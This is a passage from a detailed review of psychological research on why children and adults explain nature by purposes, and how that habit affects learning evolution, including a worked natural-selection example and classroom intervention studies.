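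The age matters because Kelemen's four- and five-year-olds already said that mountains were for climbing. If children don't understand design until six, their answers cannot have come from that understanding. Kelemen can reply that children begin with a shallow idea of purpose, based on how people use things, and only later add a maker. That would explain why the answers come first, but it would also make them weak evidence that preschool children believe in a designer.

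She also reviews evidence that young children can think about unseen agents. Many have imaginary companions by the age of three or four, although American children seem to know that these are pretend. In 2001 Justin Barrett, Rebekah Richert and Amanda Driesenga showed children a cracker box that turned out to contain pebbles and asked what someone who hadn't looked inside would think was in it. Three-year-olds said pebbles, the usual mistake on a false-belief test, and older children increasingly said crackers. When the question was about God, children of every age said pebbles. The older children evidently thought of God's mind as different from a person's, but they came from Protestant families and had probably heard that God knows everything. The three-year-olds' answers don't show that they made this distinction, because they said pebbles for people too.

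Margaret Evans asked American children aged eight to ten a more direct question about origins, how the very first sun bear got here. Roughly 70 per cent of the answers they gave in their own words referred to a creator, and the figure was about the same for children from fundamentalist Christian and non-fundamentalist homes. At ages 11 to 13, children from non-fundamentalist homes began to give different answers. This shows that creation appeals to children whose parents don't insist on it, but these American children could have heard about God from many other people.

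Nobody has directly observed the last step, in which children extend an explanation from artifacts like spoons to natural things like clouds. Kelemen has evidence against one rival account, that children copy their parents. She and her colleagues found that American parents usually answered children's questions about nature with causes rather than purposes.

### Do children who see a purpose also see a maker?

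If children think of rivers as a kind of artefact, those who say rivers have a purpose should also tend to say that somebody made them. Kelemen and DiYanni tested this in *Intuitions About Origins* (2005) with 55 children at two London schools, 31 aged about seven and 24 aged about ten. The children looked at photographs of a bird, a monkey, a mountain, a river, a thunderstorm, a flood, a hat and a boat, and answered three sets of questions.

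The experimenter began by asking why the first ever bird, river and so on existed, and the children answered in their own words. They then chose between two explanations. For the thunderstorm, the choices were that cold and warm air had rubbed together in the clouds or that the storm came to give the earth water so that everything would grow. The experimenter waited until the end to ask whether someone or something had made the first one or whether it just happened, so that the question couldn't put the idea of a maker into the children's earlier answers.

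In their own words, the children most often explained animals, mountains and rivers by a purpose, but they preferred physical causes for storms and floods. These answers are better evidence for Kelemen's view than a choice between set answers, although "Why did the first ever bird exist?" may invite a purpose more than "Why is the canyon so deep?" does. When the children named a maker, it was usually God for natural things and a person for the hat and boat, so Piaget was wrong to think that children have people in mind as the makers of natural things.

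The children's answers about purposes and makers matched only loosely. They said 66 per cent of the time that someone had made the animals, but chose a purpose for them only 45 per cent of the time. For mountains and rivers, the figures were 42 per cent for a maker and 55 per cent for a purpose. The questions differed in form, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a child can accept either idea without the other.

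Kelemen and DiYanni also checked whether children who chose a maker tended to give purposes too. The correlation was about 0.3, whether the children had thought of the purposes themselves or picked them from a pair, and it fell slightly when the researchers took age into account. A correlation of 0.3 means that one set of answers accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the other. But children who brought up a maker without prompting gave no more purposes than the rest.

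The researchers think that people who have said what a thing is for see no need to add that somebody made it. The answers about the hat and the boat support this explanation. Most of the children who chose a purpose for these objects also said that someone had made them, but only 18 per cent had mentioned both a maker and a purpose in their own words. British undergraduates, who know that people make boats, rarely mentioned both either.

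A more serious difficulty is that religious teaching could produce the correlation by itself. School records listed 40 per cent of the children as Christian and 31 per cent as Muslim, and the researchers chose not to ask parents what they taught at home. A child who has learned that God made rivers to water the land will say that rivers have a purpose and a maker, without having inferred either from man-made objects such as spoons.

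### A maker in under a second

One way round this problem is to study adults who reject religion. In *The divided mind of a disbeliever*, Järnefelt, Canfield and Kelemen (2015) used the method of hurried judgements with such adults. Participants saw photographs of natural things, such as a giraffe, a mountain and a hurricane, and answered whether "any being purposefully made" each one. The instructions said that a being might be a human, an animal, an alien, Mother Nature, God or a spiritual force. Some participants had 865 milliseconds per picture and others had unlimited time. A comparison group judged whether a *human* had made each thing, which shows how often people say "yes" by mistake.

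The researchers reasoned that if people believe in a maker only because their culture keeps mentioning one, hurrying should make believers, but not unbelievers, more likely to say "yes". They tested 352 North Americans, 127 of whom did not believe in God or any higher power, then 148 members of atheist and similar organisations, and finally 151 Finnish unbelievers. The table shows the average share of natural things to which people said "yes".

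| Participants | Some being made it, no time limit | Some being made it, hurried | A human made it, no time limit | A human made it, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious North Americans | 64% | 80% | 13% | 14% |
| Non-religious North Americans | 22% | 38% | 7% | 9% |
| Members of atheist organisations | 3% | 16% | 1% | 4% |
| Non-religious Finns | 12% | 22% | 3% | 8% |

Every group was more likely to say that some being had made nature when they had to answer quickly. Järnefelt and colleagues conclude that people have an automatic tendency to see nature as purposely made, which unbelievers normally suppress. But atheists who had to answer quickly still said "no" to 84 per cent of the pictures, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they believe in a maker by default.

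Some of the increase must also come from confusion. The pictures included cartoon characters, which somebody clearly made. Hurried atheists wrongly said "no" to 17 per cent of these, compared with 3 per cent for unhurried atheists, so these mistakes rose by as much as their "yes" answers about nature. The question about humans was meant to measure confusion, but it is easier and raises the same problem of scale as the earlier studies of hurried adults. Among the Finns, hurry roughly doubled the odds of saying that some being made a natural thing and nearly tripled the odds of saying that a human did.

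In all three studies, people who agreed with statements such as "Nature is a powerful being" or "Earth is alive" said "yes" most often. The researchers therefore looked separately at the 138 unbelievers who rejected all such statements as well as God. Across the three studies, being hurried still raised their "yes" answers by 12 percentage points when the question was about some being and by 3 when it was about a human. But among the members of atheist organisations in this stricter group, being hurried raised "yes" answers from about 1 to 5 per cent whichever question they were asked. These groups were very small, so both results are weak evidence.

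The experiment gives modest evidence that some people without a religion are drawn to the idea of a maker, particularly if they already think of nature as something that acts. It doesn't show where the idea comes from. Järnefelt and colleagues write that the role of theory of mind remains unclear, and that people's knowledge of artefacts may be a more likely source.

### Do keener mind readers see more purposes?

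If the habit comes from reading minds, people who think more about others' minds might see more purposes in nature. Willard and Norenzayan (2013), in *Cognitive biases explain religious belief, paranormal belief, and belief in life's purpose*, gave North Americans questionnaires on mentalizing (the habit of thinking about what others think and feel), seeing purposes in nature, anthropomorphism and dualism (the view that the mind is separate from the body). They fitted a path model, which estimates how strongly each tendency predicts the next when the others are held constant. They arranged the paths to run from mentalizing through the other three tendencies to belief in God, the paranormal or a purpose in life. The data are correlations, so they cannot show that the influence runs in that direction.

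Mentalizing predicted belief in God mainly through dualism, and less through belief in purposes in nature. Willard, Cingl and Norenzayan repeated the analysis in *Cognitive Biases and Religious Belief* (2020), with 2,022 people from representative samples of Czechs and Slovaks. People one standard deviation above average in mentalizing scored only 0.15 of a standard deviation above average in accepting purposes in nature. The link is probably real, but it accounts for about 2 per cent of the differences between people in accepting such purposes.

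The path from accepting purposes to believing in God had a strength of 0.02, which could easily be chance, compared with 0.26 for dualism and 0.37 for the share of people in the district who belonged to a church. Adults who saw more purposes in nature were thus scarcely more likely to believe in God, while those in districts with more church members were much more likely to. A defender of Kelemen could say that upbringing decides what adults profess and hides an intuition they share. That may be so, but then surveys of belief in God can't be evidence for the intuition either.

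Autism should give a sharper test, since many autistic people find it hard to work out what others think. Norenzayan, Gervais and Trzesniewski (2012), in *Mentalizing Deficits Constrain Belief in a Personal God*, compared 12 autistic adolescents with 13 others from the same neighbourhood in Florida. The autistic adolescents' odds of strongly believing in God were about a ninth of the others' odds. With so few people, the true ratio could have been anywhere from a hundredth to nearly one.

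The researchers then gave a questionnaire on autistic traits to 327 Canadian students and two samples of American adults, of 706 and 452 people. Most of these people would not have had an autism diagnosis. In all three samples, people with more autistic traits tended to believe in God less, and differences in mentalizing accounted for the link. In the American samples, this was true even among people who attended religious services equally often, so the link can't simply be due to autistic people avoiding crowded churches.

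*Spirituality, dimensional autism, and schizotypal traits* describes two later studies that conflict with Norenzayan's view. Paul Reddish, Panagiotis Tok and Radek Kundt found that autistic people did worse than a comparison group on tests of mind reading but were almost exactly as religious. Anthony Jack and colleagues used nine measures of mentalizing and found that none was associated with religious belief, which was instead associated with moral and emotional concern for others. *Religiosity of adults on the autism spectrum* reports an older study of two American online forums that supports Norenzayan's view. The study classified the views of 192 members of a forum for autistic people and 195 members of another forum, and found that the autistic members were less likely to follow a traditional religion. However, people who post about religion online may not be typical of either group.

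Jack's result suggests that the disagreement comes partly from how the studies measured mentalizing. The path models used the Empathy Quotient, which was also the main measure in Norenzayan's studies. It asks people to rate statements such as "I am good at predicting how someone will feel", so it records how people see themselves and may pick up kindness as well as skill. In their last study, Norenzayan and colleagues added a performance test, in which people judge feelings from photographs of eyes, and it also predicted belief. A group led by Marjaana Lindeman compared several possible sources of supernatural belief. According to the website Science on Religion, the best predictor was "ontological confusions", ahead of both empathy and seeing purposes. These confusions mix up the properties of mental and physical things, as when someone thinks that a wish can move an object.

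None of this tests Kelemen's account very directly. Her account begins with recognising goals, which children can do in infancy, long before they pass a false-belief test, whereas the adults in these studies answered questionnaires about feelings. Nearly all adults recognise goals well enough to explain what a spoon is for. The remaining differences between them might not affect how they explain rivers, just as comparing fluent readers would reveal little about whether people need to read in order to learn history. The autism studies are also indirect, because they measured belief in God. Finding out whether autistic children see fewer purposes in clouds would test Kelemen's account better.

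### Purposes without minds

The weak link between mentalizing and the habit of seeing purposes is easier to understand if people can see purposes without thinking about minds. Two other accounts explain the habit this way.

Ojalehto, Waxman and Medin, in *Teleological reasoning about nature* (2013), raise two puzzles about Kelemen's theory. Infants can already tell natural things from artefacts, so it is odd that schoolchildren should confuse them. And if people need Western science to get over the habit of seeing purposes, it is odd that many indigenous peoples without it know so much about the plants and animals around them. The researchers propose that someone who explains a thing by its purpose may be describing how living things and their surroundings depend on each other, as seen from a particular point of view. They call this the relational-deictic interpretation ("deictic" words,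 such as "here" and "this", depend on the speaker's position). On this reading, "earthworms tunnel to aerate the soil" describes what worms do for soil, without implying that anyone designed them.

The London children's answers fit this interpretation well. In their own words, they gave 119 purposes for animals, mountains and rivers, and all but ten of these benefited something other than the animal, mountain or river itself. Kelemen and DiYanni think this shows that the children treated nature like an artefact, since a hat exists for the benefit of its wearer. But a child who sees how things depend on one another would give the same kind of answer.

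The interpretation has more trouble explaining why Kelemen's preschool children said that things are "made for" something. It also doesn't explain why seven-year-olds thought that rocks were pointy so that animals wouldn't sit on them and break them, since that benefits only the rock. The second puzzle is also less of a problem for Kelemen than it looks, because someone can know exactly which animals drink at a river and still not know how the river formed.

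Tania Lombrozo and her colleagues explain the habit by how people judge explanations. When people notice that a thing's form suits a use, they take the fit as a sign that the use explains the form. Lombrozo and Emily Liquin found that people were readier to accept an unwarranted purpose when the fit was good, whether or not they were in a hurry. The cue is usually reliable for tools and for the organs of living things, but it misleads people about rivers, which suit fish well but do not exist for them.

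This can be reconciled with Lombrozo and Carey's earlier finding that adults accept a purpose only if it helped to bring the thing about. An adult who has time and knows the thing's history can check whether the purpose played a part, while a child, or an adult with three seconds, may have to judge only by how well the thing fits the purpose. On this account, the reasoning never refers to anyone's intentions. That makes it compatible with adults seeing purposes everywhere without believing in God, but it doesn't explain why children so often go on to name a maker.

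### Evidence from other cultures

Most of these studies took place in countries with a long Christian tradition, where children can hear in Genesis that God made the sun and moon to give light to the earth. China is a better place to test what children come up with by themselves. In a 2007 poll, 82 per cent of Chinese people said they had no religious belief, although folk practices such as honouring ancestors remain common.

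In *Is the bias for function-based explanations culturally universal?* (2017), Schachner, Zhu and colleagues repeated the pointy-rocks study with 48 children in Baoding, 16 in each of three school grades, and 16 undergraduates in Beijing. The first graders, who were about seven, chose explanations based on purpose as often for rocks and ponds as for the bodies of animals. The older children chose them less often for rocks, and the adults chose them only for features that help an animal itself. Kelemen had found roughly the same pattern in Britain.

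No age group chose purposes much more than half the time, the rate expected from guessing. The researchers simulated how much scores would vary if every child in a grade had the same preference, and the real scores varied far more. Some children consistently leaned towards purposes and others towards physical causes, which averaged out to about half. This rules out blind guessing, but it fits poorly with the idea that every child starts out preferring purposes.

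In a second experiment, Schachner and colleagues asked another group of 48 children, with a few from the first, why the first bird, mountain or thunderstorm came to be. When choosing between two answers, first graders picked a purpose about as often for birds and thunderstorms as for hats and boats, while adults picked one mainly for hats and boats. When the first graders answered in their own words, 39 per cent of their answers were unusable because they said they didn't know or repeated the question. The researchers suspect that children used to strict schooling were afraid to guess, and that many of the missing answers would have been purposes. That is possible, but the missing answers can't count as evidence for it.

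The Chinese study also leaves out the question that matters most for intuitive theism. The researchers had meant to ask "did someone make it", as in the London study, but could find no Mandarin phrase for it that covered gods and spirits as well as people. Their results show that Chinese children accept purposes in nature, but not whether the children think anyone intended those purposes.

Rottman, Zhu and colleagues, in *Cultural influences on the teleological stance*, tested 105 students in Beijing and gave some of them 5.3 seconds to judge each statement. Time pressure raised their acceptance of unwarranted purposes by 14 percentage points and their errors on other statements by six, but this comparison has the weakness that Roberts and colleagues found in the method. Students who knew more biology and geology accepted fewer unwarranted purposes. Stronger belief in gods was not linked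 to accepting more of them, but few of the students believed in gods at all, so a link would have been hard to detect.

The students also took the Stroop test, which measures how well someone suppresses an automatic response by having them name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. If educated adults reject purposes by suppressing the habit of seeing them, the students who did well on the test should have accepted fewer purposes. They didn't, which fits better with the view that knowledge replaces the habit.

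According to the researchers, both Chinese studies count against the relational account. In sorting experiments, Chinese adults tend to group things by how they are related, putting a monkey with a banana, while Americans put it with another animal such as a panda. If purposes express relations, Chinese adults should accept more of them than Americans do, but they accepted fewer. However, neither study measured how its participants sorted things, and putting a monkey with a banana is very different from knowing how a forest works. Ojalehto and her colleagues also had in mind people who live off the land, and students in Beijing are a poor substitute for them.

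The Quechua speakers of Peru are a better test of the relational account, since many of them farm. In 2016 Ingrid Sánchez Tapia and colleagues compared Quechua-speaking preschool children and adults with English-speaking Americans. The Quechua speakers accepted more unwarranted explanations that appeal to purpose. The relational account predicts this, but so do the other accounts. The researchers had chosen the community because its people were more religious, had less schooling and worked the land, and any of these could explain the difference. Quechua-speaking parents also often talk to their children about the purposes of natural things and about nature as something that acts, unlike the American parents in Kelemen's study.

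Krista Casler and Kelemen studied Romani adults in Romania who weren't formally religious, which helps to separate the effect of religion from that of schooling. Those with little schooling accepted purposes in nature much as young children do, so the habit doesn't simply disappear as people grow up, and it can persist without formal religion. Religion still appears to strengthen it. Diesendruck and Liat Haber found in 2009 that secular Jewish children in Israel were less inclined than Orthodox children to say that kinds of animals and people exist for a purpose.

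These studies make it unlikely that Christianity or Western philosophy created the habit, and they support Kelemen's claim that children in very different places explain nature by purpose more than educated adults do. But they can't show that the habit comes from understanding intentions, as Schachner and colleagues take their results to suggest. Children everywhere learn to recognise goals and can also see that a river suits fish, so a habit found in every culture could come from either ability.

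Kelemen's account is therefore best supported in its claims that infants read goals and that young children accept purposes in nature, and weakest in its claim that the second grows out of the first. The evidence for that link is mostly that the second comes later. The further claim that children see a maker behind the purposes has some support, from a modest correlation among 55 London children and a small effect on hurried adults. Researchers could test the link by following the same children from the age of two to seven and checking whether those who understand early why people make things are also the first to say that clouds are for raining. If Lombrozo is right, how well a purpose fits should matter instead, and a lesson on how people design tools should not make children more willing to accept a purpose that fits a cloud badly.

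## How does thinking in purposes distort explanations of evolution?

It is a mistake to say that a mountain has a purpose, but a biologist can correctly say that gills are for taking up oxygen. People usually go wrong in explaining how fish came to have gills. Many suppose that fish acquired them because they needed them, but in Charles Darwin's explanation, natural selection, needing a trait does not cause an animal to get it.

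### How a population changes

Natural selection happens when the members of a population differ from one another, they pass some of those differences on to their offspring, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The more successful variants then make up a larger share of each new generation.

*Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education* (Kampourakis, 2020) uses beetles living on brown ground to illustrate how thinking in purposes distorts explanations of evolution. Some are green and some are brown, and birds find the green ones more easily. After some generations the beetles are all brown.

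Suppose that 100 beetles out of 10,000 are brown, that offspring have their parents' colour, and that brown beetles leave 5 per cent more surviving offspring than green ones. Let p be the share of brown beetles and s their advantage, so that p is 0.01 and s is 0.05. For every one offspring that a green beetle leaves, a brown beetle leaves 1 + s. The brown beetles therefore contribute p(1 + s) to the next generation and the green ones 1 − p, which add up to 1 + ps. The new share of brown beetles, p', is their contribution divided by the total:

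p' = p(1 + s) / (1 + ps)

With these numbers p' is 0.0105/1.0005, or about 1.05 per cent. In a population that stays at 10,000, there are now about 105 brown beetles instead of 100.

The ratio of brown beetles to green ones starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 5 per cent each generation. The two colours are equally common after n generations, where 1.05ⁿ = 99, so n = log 99 / log 1.05, or about 94. Brown beetles therefore take about 94 generations to go from 1 per cent of the population to half of it, and about 94 more to reach 99 per cent. If the beetles breed once a year, the first stage takes less than a century.

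No beetle changes colour in all that time. The beetles aren't trying to hide, and the birds have no plan to make them brown. The outcome isn't guaranteed, because the formula describes averages in a large population, and luck matters a great deal while a variant is rare. In a standard model, a single new mutant with a 5 per cent advantage has only about one chance in ten of founding a lasting line. The lines that fail usually disappear while the variant is still rare.

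Once brown beetles have spread in this way, it is correct to say that their colour is for hiding. Hiding is its selected-effect function, the effect for which natural selection kept the trait. The heart's function is to pump blood. Its thumping sound is useful to doctors but is not a function, because it did not help ancestors with hearts leave more offspring. Some traits have no function in this sense. Blood, for example, is red because of the chemistry of the molecule that carries oxygen, and we need not suppose that redness helped anyone survive.

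### Animals that change because they need to

Kelemen (2011), in *Teleological minds*, sorts common mistakes about adaptation by how complete an explanation they give. The simplest explanation is that giraffes have long necks so that they can reach high food, which gives an effect of the neck but no cause. Other people say that giraffes got long necks because they needed them, which gives a cause but doesn't explain how it worked. Some people explain how by saying that giraffes stretched for high leaves until their necks grew and then passed the longer necks on. Others say that Nature or Evolution, acting as a kind of designer, gave giraffes long necks so that they would survive. Kelemen suspects that these last two groups are the hardest to teach, because they already have a complete explanation based on what somebody was trying to do.

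The beetles show where such explanations go wrong. Subtracting the old share of brown beetles from the new one gives the change in a single generation:

p' − p = sp(1 − p) / (1 + ps)

If there are no brown beetles, p is zero and so is the change, however badly the beetles need to hide. A mutation has to produce the brown variant first, and mutations do not occur because they would be useful.

What people call need does have a place in the formula, as part of s. If a drought turns green ground brown, green beetles are no longer hidden, and brown beetles gain an advantage. People who link the new colour to the new surroundings are right to do so, but they mistakenly think the surroundings change each beetle. The surroundings only affect how many offspring each kind of beetle leaves.

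Need-based explanations tend to leave out reproduction, because if every giraffe's neck grows when giraffes need it to, it makes no difference which giraffes have more young. *Understanding and acceptance of the theory of evolution in high school students in Mexico* reports that only 32 per cent of the students correctly answered a question about differential reproduction, and about 26 per cent a question on how natural selection relates to evolution. The paper attributes this to a view of evolution as something individuals do by overcoming obstacles in their own lives, such as recovering from an illness. Almost 70 per cent could still connect changes in the environment with evolution, as one would expect if they understood the role of the environment but not that of offspring.

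Kelemen thinks many students who give short explanations based on need also believe that Nature is an agent, but leave this out because it would sound unscientific. She and her colleagues gave 81 undergraduates a standard multiple-choice test on natural selection and asked how far they agreed with statements such as "I believe Earth is driven to preserve living things". Average agreement with that statement was 59 on a scale where 100 meant strong agreement. The students got 43 per cent of the test wrong, and those who saw the Earth as an agent tended to do worse. The correlation was 0.45, so one score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other.

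This is suggestive, but students who know little biology might both do badly on the test and accept a loosely worded sentence about the Earth. The study therefore cannot show that believing in a caring Earth caused the wrong answers.

### One nature for the whole species

Essentialism is a separate mistake. *Introducing CACIE*, which presents a new test of children's ideas about evolution, describes it as the assumption that members of a species share an unchanging essence. On this view, all tigers share something that makes them tigers, and the differences between them are superficial. The assumption is useful in everyday life, since someone who has learned that one tiger is dangerous can safely conclude that the others are too.

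Essentialism does not involve purpose. A person could think that species have fixed natures without thinking that any part of an animal is for anything. Essentialism makes natural selection harder to understand in a different way, by leading people to regard the differences between beetles as unimportant. Natural selection depends on those differences. In the formula, the change in each generation depends on p multiplied by 1 − p. If all the beetles are green, p is zero, and if all are brown, 1 − p is zero, so nothing changes in either case.

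The idea that species change because they need to is reinforced by the idea that all members of a species share a fixed nature, and vice versa. If all giraffes have the same nature, they all have the same need, so it seems natural that they would all change together. Someone who holds firmly to fixed natures might instead conclude that species cannot change at all. Teachers therefore have to correct both mistakes, because telling students that evolution has no goal doesn't show them that giraffes differ from one another in ways that matter to evolution.

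### Is purpose itself the mistake?

Many teachers and researchers treat any mention of purpose in a student's answer as an error. Kampourakis used to do so too, but now thinks it is misleading. As an example, he asks whether the sentence "We have a heart in order to pump blood" explains why we have hearts.

Kampourakis thinks the sentence "Hearts exist in order to pump blood" can be a correct explanation, depending on the history behind it. It is false if the speaker means that somebody designed the heart to pump, or that our ancestors acquired hearts because they needed something to pump blood. But if the speaker means that ancestors whose hearts moved blood better left more offspring, then pumping is part of the reason hearts exist. Kampourakis calls the first two explanations design teleology, with the design coming from outside the animal or from its own needs, and the third selection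 teleology. A teacher can't tell from the sentence alone which explanation a student has in mind, and so should ask what the student thinks happened.

Kampourakis concludes that the fault lies in the "design stance" and not in teleology as such. For Dennett, taking the design stance meant predicting what a thing will do by assuming that it performs its function, as a doctor properly does in expecting a heart to pump. Kampourakis uses the phrase for an intuitive tendency to see organisms as designed, even in people who believe in no designer. He is not entirely clear about where that tendency goes wrong, because he also says that inferring what a structure is for is harmless, and that trouble starts only with the further inference to a designer or a need. This second statement is more defensible, and his examples support it.

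The philosopher Robert Cummins objects that even selection teleology gets evolution wrong. He argues that rival variants of a trait usually have the same function, so the function cannot explain why one replaced the others. All early hearts pumped, but some pumped better. Cummins is right that a function doesn't explain how a trait first appeared, since the first brown beetle was brown because of a mutation. But hiding does explain why brown beetles went from 1 per cent to nearly all, because they would not have spread if brown had hidden them no better than green. Kampourakis accepts only this kind of claim, in which the effect contributed to the trait's success. He also accepts that natural selection doesn't explain every trait, because some become common by chance.

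Kampourakis suggests that teachers contrast explanations based on purpose with explanations based on evolutionary history. Students readily agree that sharks and dolphins are streamlined so that they can swim fast. But if animals have the features they need, it is odd that dolphins have to come up for air when sharks have gills. History explains the difference, since dolphins descend from land animals with lungs. He recalls a film in which orcas separated a newborn grey whale from its mother and pushed it under until it drowned, which gills would have prevented.

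A student could answer the first part of this by saying gills and lungs are two ways of meeting the same need, as engineers build different aircraft for the same route. The drowned whale is harder to dismiss because it had an unmet need. Neither example would trouble someone who believes in an outside designer with its own aims, but Kampourakis leaves explicit creationism aside. He also says researchers still have to find out whether his method works with students.

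His distinction affects how to read the research on students. A student who says "Giraffes have long necks so that they can reach high food" may think giraffes were designed, or may be shortening a sound explanation. Kelemen largely agrees with him, since she accepts that biologists can properly say that mammals evolved kidneys to filter blood. They differ mostly in emphasis, as she doubts that many students who give the short answer have the right history in mind.

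A later study by Kelemen and two colleagues supports her doubt. They asked American schoolchildren, mostly aged seven to nine, to write down why an imaginary animal had changed over time. Most of the children who gave a purpose also described an incorrect process. At that age, at least, a short answer that gives a purpose is seldom shorthand for natural selection.

### Does the habit hold students back?

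Students who explain evolution by purposes also tend to do badly on tests of natural selection. Thinking in purposes might make natural selection harder to learn, or students who haven't learned it well might keep thinking in purposes. The tests of purpose-based thinking and of natural selection might also be measuring the same misunderstanding.

In 2017 Elizabeth Barnes, Margaret Evans and others reported on 190 undergraduates in a semester-long American course on evolutionary medicine, which uses evolution to explain why people get ill. On the first and last days, the students took a 20-question test of natural selection and rated three statements that treat evolution as having a goal, such as that evolutionary changes arise in response to an organism's needs. At the start, the researchers also asked about religion, the parents' attitudes, and whether the students thought evolution explains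 the origin of viruses, reptiles and humans.

The average test score rose from 14.1 to 16.4, and agreement with the three statements fell from 3.8 to 2.4 on a five-point scale. The students who still agreed most at the end had learned least. Each extra point of agreement was associated with a final score about 0.8 of a question lower, after accounting for the student's first score and other answers. Religion, parents' attitudes and acceptance of evolution did not predict how much students learned.

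Barnes and her colleagues concluded that thinking in purposes affects students' ability to learn natural selection. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the ratings that predicted learning came from the last day of the course. A student who has understood natural selection will reject the idea that animals change because they need to, so the learning could have produced the ratings. The three statements that students rated are themselves mistakes about natural selection, and the researchers chose them from errors that earlier students had made in the same course. The evidence would have been stronger if agreement on the first day had predicted who learned less.

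A stronger test is to change how students think about purpose and then see whether they understand evolution better. Jason Wingert and colleagues tried this in a course on evolution and human health at a small public college in the southeastern United States. The lecturer defined teleological reasoning and contrasted it with the evolutionary explanation of giraffes' necks and walking upright. Students had to find and correct the purpose-based statement on quizzes. They also looked for such statements in their reading, wrote about their own thinking, and discussed cases where a biologist's "in order to" was a fair summary of natural selection. The same professor taught a second group human physiology without these lessons.

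The 48 students who completed the surveys in the evolution course rated their agreement with 20 statements that assigned unwarranted purposes, taken from the study of hurried physical scientists. Their average agreement fell from 3.0 to 2.0 out of five, with declines in all but two students. Their average score on 14 questions about natural selection rose from 9.0 to 10.3. The 26 students in the physiology course showed no reliable change on any of these measures. A smaller pilot by Wingert and a colleague had reported similar gains in 2021.

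The comparison group shows that students don't improve just by taking the same test twice or growing a few months older. But the physiology students in that group had no course on evolution, so the comparison can't show that the lessons about purpose made the difference. Barnes's students are in some ways a better comparison, although they were at another university. The description of their course mentions no special lessons about purpose, yet their test scores rose by 12 percentage points, compared with nine for Wingert's students. Wingert and colleagues also found that agreement with purpose-based explanations at the end of the course did not predict understanding after accounting for students' first scores, which conflicts with Barnes's result.

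They analysed only unwarranted appeals to purpose, so it is unknown whether students also became suspicious of legitimate ones. That matters if Kampourakis is right, because a student who learns to reject every "in order to" has learned to avoid a phrase, and will also reject the true statement that hearts exist to pump blood.

Hartelt and Martens (2024), in *Influence of self-assessment and conditional metaconceptual knowledge on students' self-regulation*, ran a much larger experiment with a stronger design, testing two activities with 730 biology students in the upper years of German secondary schools. In one, students went back over explanations of evolution they had written earlier and marked which of their ideas were intuitive and which were scientific. In the other, students learned where intuitive thinking works and where it doesn't. For example, it makes sense to say that someone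 went to the kitchen to get a glass of water, but not that elephants grew longer trunks to reach food. Separate groups did the first activity, the second, both or neither, and a further group served as an additional control.

Students who marked their own work or learned where purposes apply explained evolution better afterwards than those whose lessons had not addressed their own ideas. Both activities led students to use more scientific ideas, but only learning where purposes apply reduced the intuitive ones. It also made students better at spotting unsuitable wording. Hartelt and Martens (2024) add in *Enhancing Self-Regulation of Intuitive Thinking in The Context of Evolution*, a short account for teachers, that the students still benefited at a later follow-up test. In another summary, *Students’ knowledge and awareness of intuitions support scientific understanding of evolution*, they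 point out that the groups that did the activities outperformed the control group despite spending less time on scientific content.

This is the best evidence that intuitive thinking gets in the way of understanding evolution, because the researchers changed how students handled their intuitions and the students' explanations improved. Students could have expressed fewer intuitive ideas because they avoided suspicious phrases, but that would not lead them to mention more scientific ones. The activities covered essentialism and anthropomorphism as well as thinking in purposes, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from correcting each.

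In *Self-regulatory and metacognitive instruction regarding student conceptions* (2024), the same two researchers tested the activities with 602 students and found that marking one's own ideas was mentally demanding, which cancelled part of its benefit. For example, a student who had written that the cheetah "had to change" to become more competitive needed to recognise this as an idea about goals while still learning what a scientific explanation would be. Learning where purposes apply was no more demanding than ordinary lessons. Neither activity made students less confident in their abilities.

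### Starting with five-year-olds

American schools usually leave a full explanation of natural selection until students are 13 or older. Kelemen thinks this gives children years to build up mistaken theories, and that it would be better to teach them the correct theory first. In *Young Children Can Be Taught Basic Natural Selection Using a Picture-Storybook Intervention* (2014), Kelemen, Emmons and colleagues tried this with children aged five to eight.

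Researchers wrote a ten-page picture book about imaginary mammals called pilosas, some with wide trunks and some with thin. The climate changes, and the insects that pilosas eat move into deep, narrow tunnels. Pilosas with thin trunks can still reach the insects, so they stay healthy and have more young, who inherit thin trunks. The book never says that the animals wanted or needed to change. Before and after hearing it, children explained how other imaginary animals had changed. They got no credit if they said at any point that individual animals had acquired the useful trait during their lives.

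Beforehand, 11 per cent of the 28 children aged five and six in the first experiment could explain the change by differences in survival, and afterwards 54 per cent could. Among the 33 children aged seven and eight, the share rose from about 42 to 90 per cent. Both groups could apply the explanation to an animal they had not heard about, though the older children did slightly worse on the new animal at first. Forty-four of the children came back three months later and showed no reliable loss of what they had learned.

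For a second experiment, with 32 new children, the researchers rewrote the book so that the change took many generations, and added that animals keep the traits they have at birth. None of the younger children had given a correct explanation beforehand, and 82 per cent did afterwards, although this fell to 51 per cent for a new animal. All 16 older children succeeded. The experimenters also prompted the children in this experiment more often to continue their explanations, so the revised book may not be the only reason for the better results.

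Neither experiment had a comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering similar questions repeatedly, although it is very unlikely that five-year-olds worked out natural selection within an hour from the questions alone. More importantly, the researchers never compared the book with one that used the language of needs and goals, so the experiments show that young children can learn the explanation, but not that avoiding purposes made it learnable.

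In *Changing Minds With the Story of Adaptation*, Emmons, Smith and Kelemen (2016) noted another limitation, that the children had learned in a laboratory. The later study of children's written explanations took the book into ordinary classrooms, where six teachers read it to their classes and ran an activity that simulated natural selection. The 220 children in the analysis understood natural selection much better afterwards.

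That study also compared children who at first explained the change through purposes with children who at first had other serious misunderstandings. If purposes were a special obstacle, the first group should have learned less, but they did not. Kelemen and her colleagues suggest that these children knew more facts about animals to start with, which may have made up for the obstacle. The researchers also suspect that some of the other misunderstandings involved purposes that the children didn't put into words. Both are possible, but the simplest interpretation is that explaining the change through purposes is no harder to correct than the other misunderstandings.

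Children may rely on purposes less than researchers expect. *Following Darwin's footsteps* describes a mathematical activity that improved primary-school children's understanding of natural selection, and reports that the children gave unexpectedly few purpose-based answers. This doesn't fit well with the theory that children explain things by purpose by default, although how often they give such answers has depended a good deal on how the question is asked.

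### Understanding evolution and accepting it

People can understand natural selection and still deny that it produced human beings, or accept evolution without understanding it. Most of Kelemen's 81 undergraduates did the latter. Their average agreement that natural selection explains human origins was 82 per cent, but they got more than two-fifths of the test wrong.

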